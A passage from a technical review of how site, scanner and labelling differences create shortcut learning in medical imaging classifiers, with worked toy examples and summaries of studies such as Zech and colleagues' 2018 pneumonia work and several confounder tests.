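Two hospitals can also label the same image differently. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) defines annotation shift as a change in P(assigned label | true state), which separates it from differences in how sick the patients are or how the images look.

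Suppose two hospitals see the same mix of patients: 40% clearly diseased, 20% borderline and 40% clearly healthy. The first hospital labels borderline cases as diseased, and the second labels them as healthy. A model that ignores the hospital flags 90% of the clearly diseased patients, 50% of the borderline ones and 10% of the clearly healthy ones. The first hospital records more disease, so it is site 1. Sensitivity there is 77%, because the diseased group includes the borderline cases, and specificity is 90%. At site 2, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 77%. The slope is −0.07.

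A negative slope of this kind can cancel the positive slope from a real shortcut. If the hospital with the stricter rule sees so much more disease that it is still site 1, the labelling difference produces a positive slope, the same pattern a shortcut produces.

A network may also learn to recognise the hospital and apply that hospital's rule. If the network flagged 90% of borderline cases at site 1 and 10% at site 2, its sensitivity and specificity would be 90% at both sites. The curve would be flat, even though similar borderline patients got different answers depending on the hospital.

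To detect a labelling difference, Ianatchkova trains one model at each hospital and tests it at the other. A model trained on the looser labels should call too many patients diseased at the stricter hospital, and a model trained on the stricter labels should call too few diseased at the looser one. In experiments with artificial data and X-rays of hip osteoarthritis, this pattern of errors differed from those caused by differences in prevalence or image acquisition.

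The method also checks whether a classifier can tell the two hospitals' images apart, because images that look different can produce similar errors. Most pairs of hospitals will fail this check, which leaves the result in doubt. Similar disease rates don't rule out different labeling rules, since sicker patients and a stricter rule can offset each other. A more direct approach is to have the same readers relabel a random sample from each cell without knowing the hospital, or to use biopsy results or later diagnoses as the label.

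### A scanner effect that resembles the disease

Balanced training data do not guarantee a flat curve. Suppose disease raises the brightness of an image by one standard deviation, and the scanner at site 1 raises it by half a standard deviation. A model trained on balanced data will learn that brightness is a sign of disease. With a cut-off midway between the diseased and healthy averages, its sensitivity is 77% at site 1 and 60% at site 2, its specificity is 60% at site 1 and 77% at site 2, and its slope is 0.09. The slope is above zero because the scanner affects the model's scores, even though the model never learned to associate site with disease.

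Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues prove this for linear models. The expected error on a test set includes a term for the covariance between the attribute and the outcome, and training on balanced data does not remove that term. They propose estimating the attribute's effect on each feature from the training data and subtracting it from both the training and test data. They tried this on movement data from people with and without Parkinson's disease, with age as the attribute. When the link between age and disease reversed, performance dropped less than with methods that adjusted only the training data.

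The adjustment requires knowing the attribute for every new patient. It is not always needed, because the photoacoustic models trained on balanced data had nearly flat curves without it.

### Shortcuts that leave the curve flat

A test that varies acquisition site can miss a shortcut that varies within each site. Suppose both hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to leave the ward, so that 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones have portable X-rays. A model that recognises only the portable scanner has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% at both hospitals. Its curve is flat at 80%, so both the slope and the level look good. When the evaluator repeats the test with scanner type as the attribute, the slope rises to 0.5.

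Comparing false-alarm rates among healthy patients can reveal such a cue. In this example, the model flags every healthy patient with a portable X-ray as diseased, and no other healthy patients. Evaluators can make the same comparison for wards, scanner models and visible objects. Cajas and colleagues list cues found in earlier studies, including chest drains, rulers and left/right markers. In the hip-fracture study, matching on age and sex barely changed the AUROC, but also matching on hospital processes reduced it to chance.

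Two cues can also cancel each other out. In the next example, a model gives higher scores to images from site 1 and to patients over 60, who make up 25% of each group at site 1 and 75% at site 2.

| Share the model calls diseased | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, 60 or under | 70% | 60% |
| Diseased, over 60 | 90% | 80% |
| All diseased | 75% | 75% |
| Healthy, 60 or under | 20% | 10% |
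| Healthy, over 60 | 40% | 30% |
| All healthy | 25% | 25% |

The overall slope is zero, but within each age group it is 0.05. An evaluator can detect this by calculating the slope separately for each level of any other attribute that differs between the sites, or by matching on that attribute.

Clearer images at one site also leave the slope at zero, because the differences in sensitivity and specificity cancel. The flat curve correctly indicates that there is no shortcut, but patients at the other site still get less accurate results, which only the separate cell results show. The differences cancel only if half of the test images show disease. If 10% do, sensitivity affects the slope more, and the same model has a slope of 0.07.

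If nobody recorded the attribute, the evaluator cannot calculate a slope. Tan and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot identify a change in the link between source and label if the source is unknown and has no proxy. Image files and order records sometimes list the scanner or ward. For a visible cue such as a chest drain, a reader can label a sample of images from each group.

### Age, sex and other attributes with a real link to disease

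A diagnosis should not depend on the make of the scanner. Whether it should depend on age or sex is harder to judge, because they can affect a patient's risk. Brown and colleagues note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. Ignoring such information can make a model less accurate.

If "site 1" in the toy case from the beginning meant older patients, and the φ of 0.6 reflected a real difference in risk, the model that used both kinds of evidence would be right on 88% of patients, compared with 75% for the disease-only model. A positive slope would then show how much the model's performance depended on that difference in risk staying the same. The inverted test set would represent a population in which younger people had more of the disease, which may not exist.

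The first argument against using the attribute is that the errors fall unevenly across patients. The same toy model is right on 95% of patients who fit the pattern and 60% of those who do not, who would be younger people with the disease and older people without it. Brown and colleagues give as examples men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma. They also warn that a model may give the attribute too much weight compared with direct evidence of disease. A doctor who already considers the patient's age may then count it twice.

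Data collection can also exaggerate a real link. In the original chest X-ray collection, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average only about three years older than patients without it. In Brown and colleagues' biased set the gap was 11 years, so a model trained on it would learn a much larger difference in risk. For someone who thinks a diagnosis should rest only on visible disease, any slope measures an unwanted dependence, and even a small one matters because the errors fall on the same groups each time.

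Brown and colleagues take a position between these two. They call an attribute's effect a shortcut if it makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving overall performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. Because they treat race as a social construct, they consider any use of it in a prediction likely to be a shortcut. They varied how strongly models for detecting an enlarged heart encoded race, and some of the altered models were fairer than the original and performed just as well.

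An evaluator should therefore decide before the test whether the model may use the attribute. If it may, the most relevant part of the curve is near the φ that population data support. Even then, the report should give sensitivity and specificity for each group.

### When a model unaffected by site has a flat curve

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use causal reasoning to work out how a model should behave if an attribute does not affect it. They call a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction would be the same if only that attribute were different. If the attribute is the scanner, the same patient would get the same result on either machine. Few data sets contain images of the same patient from both machines, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data.

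The conditions depend on whether the disease causes the appearance of the image or the image causes the label. A tumour confirmed by biopsy is an example of the first case, which they call anti-causal because the model works backwards from effect to cause. In their causal graph for this case, an invariant model meets the condition that Tan and colleagues derived for a zero slope, with f(X) as the model's output, Z as the attribute and Y as the label:

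f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Tan and colleagues use this to prove that the model's risk, meaning its average loss, stays constant as the disease rates at the two sites change, provided that the overall share of diseased patients stays the same:

risk = share diseased × average loss among the diseased + share healthy × average loss among the healthy

The right-hand side does not depend on how disease is distributed between the sites, which is another reason to keep the share of diseased images fixed along the curve.

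In the opposite case, the label depends on the image. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, where readers vote after reading the text. A radiologist's diagnosis from the X-ray alone is arguably another. If a hidden common cause links site and label, an invariant model's output should be independent of site across all patients, rather than within each label. Its sensitivity can then differ between sites, so its curve need not be flat.

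Tan and colleagues show that constant risk is still possible in this direction under two extra conditions. First, once site is known, the part of the image that site does not affect must contain all the image's information about the label. Second, the label must stay the same if the site changes, which is not true when hospitals have different labelling rules.

Veitch and colleagues tested their account on clothing reviews, using test sets with different correlations between the label and the reviewer's opinion of the product. Models trained with a penalty that matched the causal direction held up best when the correlation changed. In the anti-causal data, the penalty designed for the other direction made models more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

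The condition fails when one site has sicker patients, even if disease causes the image. Doctors refer sicker patients to that site, so severity is correlated with the scanner even though the scanner does not cause it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards useful information in situations like this. A penalty that forces equal sensitivity at both sites could therefore harm a model that detects severity correctly.

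They also show that an invariant model is not always the best one. In a medical version of their example, the scanner at site 1 is sharp enough to show a fine line in diseased lungs, but the scanner at site 2 never shows it. A model that uses only this line has 100% sensitivity at site 1, zero sensitivity at site 2, and 100% specificity at both. Its slope is 0.25, but its balanced accuracy is above 50% at every φ except −1. If the images contained no other evidence, an invariant model could only guess, so removing the slope would make the diagnosis worse.

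### Shuffling labels within each site

Three other tests can help explain a slope. One is the restricted permutation test, which retrains the model on disease labels shuffled within each site. In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) repeats this many times to get a distribution of AUROCs, measured on test labels shuffled the same way. This shuffling preserves the link between site and disease, so an average AUROC well above 0.5 is meant to show that the training method picks up site.

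The distribution can also show whether the original classifier learned anything about the disease itself, in addition to the site. In one simulation with a strong shortcut, the shuffled AUROCs centred near 0.9, but the real AUROC was about 0.98 (p < 0.0001), so the classifier had learned the disease too. In another, the real AUROC of about 0.75 was typical of the shuffled ones (p = 0.59), and the classifier had learned only the shortcut.

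Ferrari and colleagues pointed out that the average overstates the effect of site because many patients keep their correct label after the shuffle. When φ is high enough, the test can therefore indicate a shortcut that does not exist.

Chaibub Neto came to agree. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, derive the size of the error for linear models. If all variables have a variance of 1, the average covariance between a feature and the shuffled labels is:

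direct effect of site × φ + direct effect of disease × φ²

Only the first term comes from site. At φ = 0.6, the test wrongly attributes 36% of the disease's direct effect to site, and at φ = 0.9 it attributes 81%. The comparison that tests for learning beyond site is still valid because its null hypothesis is that disease has no direct effect, which makes the second term zero.

The 2019 paper recommends against using the average to measure a confounder's contribution, but *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana, 2025) still uses restricted permutation tests to quantify confounding bias. In 2019, Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed instead checking which variables remain related after a correction. If the correction has removed the attribute from the features, the scores should be independent of the attribute among people with the same diagnosis,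 which is the condition for a flat curve in the anti-causal case. In smartphone data on Parkinson's disease, the check showed that a common correction, regressing age out of the features, had not stopped the classifier from learning age.

### Spisak's partial and full confounder tests

*Statistical Quantification of Confounding Bias in Predictive Modelling* (Spisak, 2021) offers two tests that need only the predictions, the true labels and the attribute, so they work on a finished model without retraining. They can also handle age as a number instead of dividing patients into two groups.

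The partial confounder test checks whether predictions are related to the attribute among patients with the same label. It estimates how the attribute depends on the label, then creates shuffled copies of the attribute that preserve this relationship. If the real attribute explains more of the variation in the predictions than almost all the shuffled copies, the p-value is low and the predictions depend on the attribute.

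The full confounder test shuffles the labels instead, while preserving their relationship with the attribute. Its null hypothesis is that the attribute accounts for all the model's predictive performance. A low p-value is therefore evidence that some of the performance comes from something other than the attribute, whereas in the partial test it is evidence of confounding.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test had a detection rate of at least 94% for a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 50 people, the rate was between 38% and 84% even for a confounder that explained about 12%. A high p-value from a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores site.

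Spisak applied the tests to models that predicted autism from brain scans in the ABIDE collection. The imaging centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions (partial test, p < 0.0001). Correcting the data with ComBat reduced the second figure to 5%. Spisak describes this correction as apparently effective, but the partial test still gave p = 0.009. In the abstract of the published version, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (2022), Spisak is more cautious and concludes that leading corrections may fail in several cases.

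After ComBat, the predictions explained 17% of the variation in diagnosis, up from 12.6%. *Confound-leakage* advises researchers to investigate such a rise, because removing a confounder can leak information about the label into the features.

Correcting for head movement by regression increased the share of variation in predictions that movement explained from 11.1% to 35.9%, and nearly eliminated the model's ability to predict the diagnosis. The full test gave p = 0.1, so it could not rule out that movement accounted for everything the model still predicted.

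Brain-imaging researchers still use both tests, for example in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* and *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*. For someone who already has a slope, the tests mainly add a p-value and the ability to test continuous attributes. The partial test does not show whether the model uses a shortcut or one site has sicker patients, because both make scores differ between sites among patients with the same label. It can also miss effects that cancel. If scores at site 1 are higher for diseased patients and lower by the same amount for healthy ones, the overall correlation with site may not change.

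### Changing how strongly the model encodes the attribute

Shortcut testing, the method of Brown and colleagues, can help to separate a shortcut from case mix because it changes how much information the model encodes about an attribute, such as acquisition site. The method adds a second output to the network that predicts the attribute, and multiplies that output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network keep more information about the attribute, and a negative one makes it discard some. If the model uses the attribute as a shortcut, its performance should become more equal between groups as it loses that information. If the performance gap between sites arises because some have sicker patients, it should stay largely unchanged.

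For chest X-rays, they used 25 factors and trained five models with each, for a total of 125 models per training set. They measured how accurately age could be predicted from each model's internal output, and how much the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate varied with age. They calculated the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and this variation in performance. A negative correlation means models with less information about age performed more equally across ages.

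| Training set and task | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, 11-year age gap | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age gap removed | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | −0.18 | 0.07 |

An evaluator could use the slope as the measure of inequality and site as the attribute. The method requires training many models, so its results apply to a training method rather than a single finished product. It also detects a shortcut without measuring its size. The factors have to substantially change how strongly the models encode the attribute, and a strongly negative factor can remove signs of disease along with it. Brown and colleagues excluded chest X-ray models with an AUROC below 0.8 from this analysis.

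The acne models were much less sensitive in older patients, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main reason. They suggest other possible causes, such as the disease looking different in some groups, too few examples, or less reliable labels. But the correlation for acne is almost as strong as the one they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original chest X-ray data. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, but the difference between them is too small to show that one set of models used age and the other did not.

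## What the test says about a hospital not in the data

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the link it learned between site and disease does not hold there, or because the images look unlike any in its training data. A resampled stress test measures the effect of a changed link but not of unfamiliar images, because the evaluator builds every test set from hospitals already in the data.

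A model with a flat curve can therefore still fail on a new scanner. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased ones at both original hospitals. With a cut-off of 1, sensitivity and specificity are 84% at each hospital, so the curve's slope is zero. The table shows what happens when a third hospital uses the same model and cut-off.

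| Scanner at the new hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces similar images | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Raises every score by 1.5 | 99% | 31% | 65% | 0.92 |
| Blurs the disease, so diseased patients average 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 57% | 0.64 |

A new cut-off would fix the model on the scanner that raises every score, but not on the scanner that blurs the signs of disease. The hip-fracture model from Adelaide had a milder form of the cut-off problem at Stanford, where it still ranked patients well but missed more fractures.

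Unfamiliar images may affect only some of a hospital's patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a method that divides an external hospital's patients by how closely they resemble the development data. Performance was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients, but the gap was not visible in the overall external result, which averaged the two groups.

Testing more attributes may not solve the problem. *Beyond Structured Attributes* (Hoebel, Fernando and Lotter, 2024) compared models trained on two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The models differed systematically in their predictions for individual images, and attributes such as the patient's sex or position did not fully explain the differences. An evaluator could find a flat curve for every recorded attribute and still miss differences like these.

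### The 2018 pneumonia study

The best-known evidence on new hospitals comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained models on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

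| AUROC by training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

External performance was significantly worse than internal performance in three of five comparisons. The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse at the other's hospital, and the joint model did worse in Indiana than on the pooled test set. The two single-hospital models showed no significant drop in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

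Most of the joint model's AUROC of 0.931, the highest in the table, reflects the difference between the hospitals. The correlation between hospital and disease (φ) in the pooled collection is 0.49. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUROC of 0.861. In about three-quarters of the diseased–healthy pairs in the pooled test set, the diseased patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. The published figures imply that the joint model ranked at least 97% of these pairs correctly. Within the two hospitals separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

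Fewer than 2% of the pairs have a diseased patient from the NIH and a healthy one from Mount Sinai. The pooled AUROC therefore gives almost no information about A21, and the published results are not enough to calculate the joint model's slope.

When a model moves to a single new hospital, all the images come from one site, so φ between hospital and disease is undefined and recognising the hospital cannot help to rank the patients. The within-site AUROCs are therefore a more sensible guide than any point on the curve. They were 0.73 and 0.81, and the joint model's AUROC in Indiana was 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), well below the pooled 0.931. This is only one comparison, and the interval is wide.

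Cut-offs are harder to transfer than rankings, because a model that depends on site may score the new hospital's images as if they came from either of the old ones. Zech and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with observed rates on calibration plots, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images.

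The hospitals also differed in case mix and labelling. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. These differences may have caused some of the performance loss at external hospitals.

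### Reading the hospital and the department

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were strong clues, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

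A network also identified which department within Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, correctly classifying all 5,805 test images from inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A team that trains and uses a model at one hospital may therefore still need a stress test that treats the department or scanner as the site.

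External validation can also miss a shortcut that hospitals share, such as using portable scanners for the sickest patients. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such a shortcut might do well at new hospitals but still be of little clinical use.

### Engineering the pneumonia rates

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, and it was equally common in men and women, but its split between the hospitals varied. The φ values below are calculated from these rates. When 5% of patients have the disease, φ cannot exceed 0.23, so the most unequal cohorts are close to that limit.

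| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Training φ | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.18 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.18 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.22 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal pneumonia rates performed almost identically inside and outside its training hospitals. The other four scored higher inside those hospitals and lower outside them. This is the study's clearest evidence that a link between hospital and disease can make an internal result misleading, because the cohorts came from the same hospitals and had the same size and overall pneumonia rate.

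Most of the gap came from inflated internal scores. The network in the first row has an internal AUROC 0.160 higher than the balanced network's and an Indiana AUROC 0.091 lower. The external intervals are also wide (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network). The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the internal scores were too high than that the shortcut harmed patients in Indiana.

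### When a second hospital's data make things worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a new hospital's images to the training data, a natural response to poor external results, can make performance worse. They used nine labels and four chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, from Spain). For each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on a single hospital and another on both, then tested each network on patients from both hospitals. They measured accuracy in the worst of the four cells.

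Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the added images came from a hospital in the test. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the cells where hospital and disease agreed and fell in the cells where they conflicted, as would happen if the network had started using the hospital to predict disease. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

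A shortcut may not explain the whole decline. The median accuracy in the worst cell was 16% for pneumonia. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare can make a network less likely to classify any image as diseased, which lowers sensitivity everywhere. Reporting A12 and A21 would help separate the two effects, because neither measure depends on a cut-off.

Using only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray, a network could tell with 99.6% accuracy whether the image came from the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert pair or the NIH and PadChest pair. It identified the exact collection with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded the source of an X-ray, and their internal output could distinguish hospitals that were not in the training data.

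Discarding images to equalise the disease rates improved on the unbalanced two-hospital network in 45 of the 47 settings where adding data had hurt performance, but only 33 of those 45 balanced networks beat the one trained on a single hospital. In the 61 settings where adding data had not hurt performance, balancing made it worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

The effect also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but often did harm with pneumonia, which is harder to detect. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, show a similar pattern. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained a network that could tell which of five cohorts an ECG came from with 93.4% accuracy. Pooling the cohorts caused bias only when the outcome was both hard to detect, unlike the patient's sex, and more common in some cohorts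 than in others.

### Internal estimates beside external results

Several teams have tried to predict external performance without labelled images from the new hospital, and have compared their estimates with real results.

*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) describes the method closest to a resampled stress test. The method reweights patients in the original data until their averages match statistics that the other hospital has published, such as the share of diseased patients who smoke. Many sets of weights would do this, so the method uses the most even one and then calculates the model's AUROC on the reweighted patients.

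They tried this on patient records rather than images. For one stroke score, the interval around the estimate included the published external AUROC in three of six databases, and in two others the estimate was closer to it than the internal result was. The method fails if the new hospital has a kind of patient missing from the original data. This is sometimes obvious because no weights can reproduce the published averages. In simulations, the estimates got worse when relationships between patient characteristics changed in ways that the published averages did not capture.

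Developers with data from several hospitals can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) did this with 103,438 ECGs from five sources in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They held back one source as the "new" hospital and estimated performance there from the other four. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. Leaving out whole sources brought the average error to between −0.03 and 0.004, but individual estimates could still be far off.

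Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, need only one source. They shuffle the pixels of every image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark, and train a second model on the result. Whatever this model achieves above chance, they count as a shortcut:

estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − AUROC on shuffled images + 0.5

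For a MIMIC-CXR model, this gives an estimate of 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5, or about 0.73 before the figures are rounded, and the real AUROC on CheXpert was 0.73. The estimate was less accurate for an ECG model, at 0.52 compared with a real external AUROC of 0.70. In three of the six comparisons between general chest X-ray collections, the estimate was no closer to the real external AUROC than the ordinary internal result was. The method assumes that brightness patterns never carry over to another hospital, and it misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position.

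If the new hospital can supply unlabelled images, researchers can also estimate a model's performance there from its own confidence. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested several such methods on three chest X-ray collections. They also added white bars to images, mostly those with fluid around the lungs, and resampled the test set to vary the share of images following this pattern from 0% to 100%. The estimates dropped as that share fell, but when most images went against the pattern, and a warning mattered most, they were still too optimistic.

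The errors in the table are average absolute errors in AUROC, except where noted. The figures for Ong Ly and colleagues are calculated from their 11 published comparisons.

| Method | Data | Error of the estimate | Error of the ordinary internal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching published statistics (El-Hay and Yanover) | Simulated patients | 0.01 to 0.04 | about 0.11 |
| Leaving out one source (Leinonen and colleagues) | ECGs, four models | 0.03 to 0.14 (root mean square) | 0.05 to 0.16 (root mean square) |
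| Shuffling (Ong Ly and colleagues) | X-rays, CT, ECGs, lung sounds, notes | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Model confidence (Flühmann and colleagues) | Chest X-rays | 0.05 (accuracy) | not reported |

None of these studies compares the slope of a model's performance curve with its loss of performance at an external hospital, so whether a steeper slope predicts a larger loss appears to be an open question. The pathology experiments by Grisi and colleagues address a similar question, but they concern encoders and repeated training, not the slope of a finished model. A direct study would need many models with different slopes, each tested at several external hospitals.

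### Reading expected performance off the curve

The curve can still give a useful forecast when the attribute under test varies within the place where the model will be used. The attribute might be the patient's sex, or the scanner type if a new hospital has both of the types in the data. It might also be the hospital itself, if the model will be used at both original hospitals but their disease rates have changed.

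Suppose a new hospital takes half of its X-rays on scanner A and half on scanner B, and 10% of its patients have the disease. In the original data, the model's sensitivity was 90% on scanner A and 70% on scanner B, and its specificity was 75% on A and 90% on B. The forecast of the model's performance at the new hospital depends on which patients the hospital sends to each scanner.

| Disease rate, scanner A / B | φ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
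|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 5% | +0.17 | 85.0% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| 10% / 10% | 0 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| 5% / 15% | −0.17 | 75.0% | 82.1% | 78.5% |

The evaluator has to use a curve whose disease share and scanner share match the new hospital's. The standard curve, with both shares at one half, would give 82.7% for the first row instead of 84.0%. The slope here is 0.16, so an error of 0.1 in φ changes the forecast by 1.6 percentage points, and the change is proportional to the slope.

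The hospital's past radiology reports may be enough to estimate φ, if they record the scanner. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to estimate it from unlabelled images when there are no reports. Developers first train a network to give the probability that an image belongs to each of the four cells. For each new image, they divide these probabilities by the cells' shares in the training data, multiply them by a guess at the new shares, and rescale them to add up to 1. They average the results over all the new images to get the next guess, and repeat until the shares settle.

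The estimated shares can also improve the predictions. In a test on CheXpert, Sun and colleagues plotted AUROC against the correlation in the new data. An ordinary model got worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while models trained to ignore the attribute performed about the same at every correlation. Models adjusted to the new shares did better than those trained to ignore the attribute, especially when the correlation was strong in either direction.

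Both the forecast and this way of estimating φ assume that the images within each cell look the same at the new hospital as in the original data. The forecast also requires the same labelling rules and cut-off. Tan and colleagues advise monitoring α after deployment, and this advice also applies to φ because φ can drift.

A hospital can check the forecast without labels by counting how many patients the model calls diseased. In the first row of the table, this should be about 24% of patients. If it is 50%, something in the forecast is wrong. At a hospital with a disease rate of 10% and similar images, the model at the start of this section would call 23% of patients diseased. The scanner that raises every score would push this to 72%, which would be obvious. The scanner that blurs the disease would lower it to 17%, which could easily be mistaken for a slightly healthier group of patients.

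Even a good forecast leaves considerable uncertainty about performance at a new hospital. A clinical prediction model's AUROC typically varies by about 0.05 between settings, according to Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, a lay summary of research by van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues. A model whose average AUROC is 0.70 could therefore score from 0.60 to 0.80 at a particular hospital.

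A small labelled sample from the new hospital would narrow this range. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients and an accuracy of about 80% in each group, the 95% margin for balanced accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the drops of 19 and 27 points in balanced accuracy on the two new scanners.
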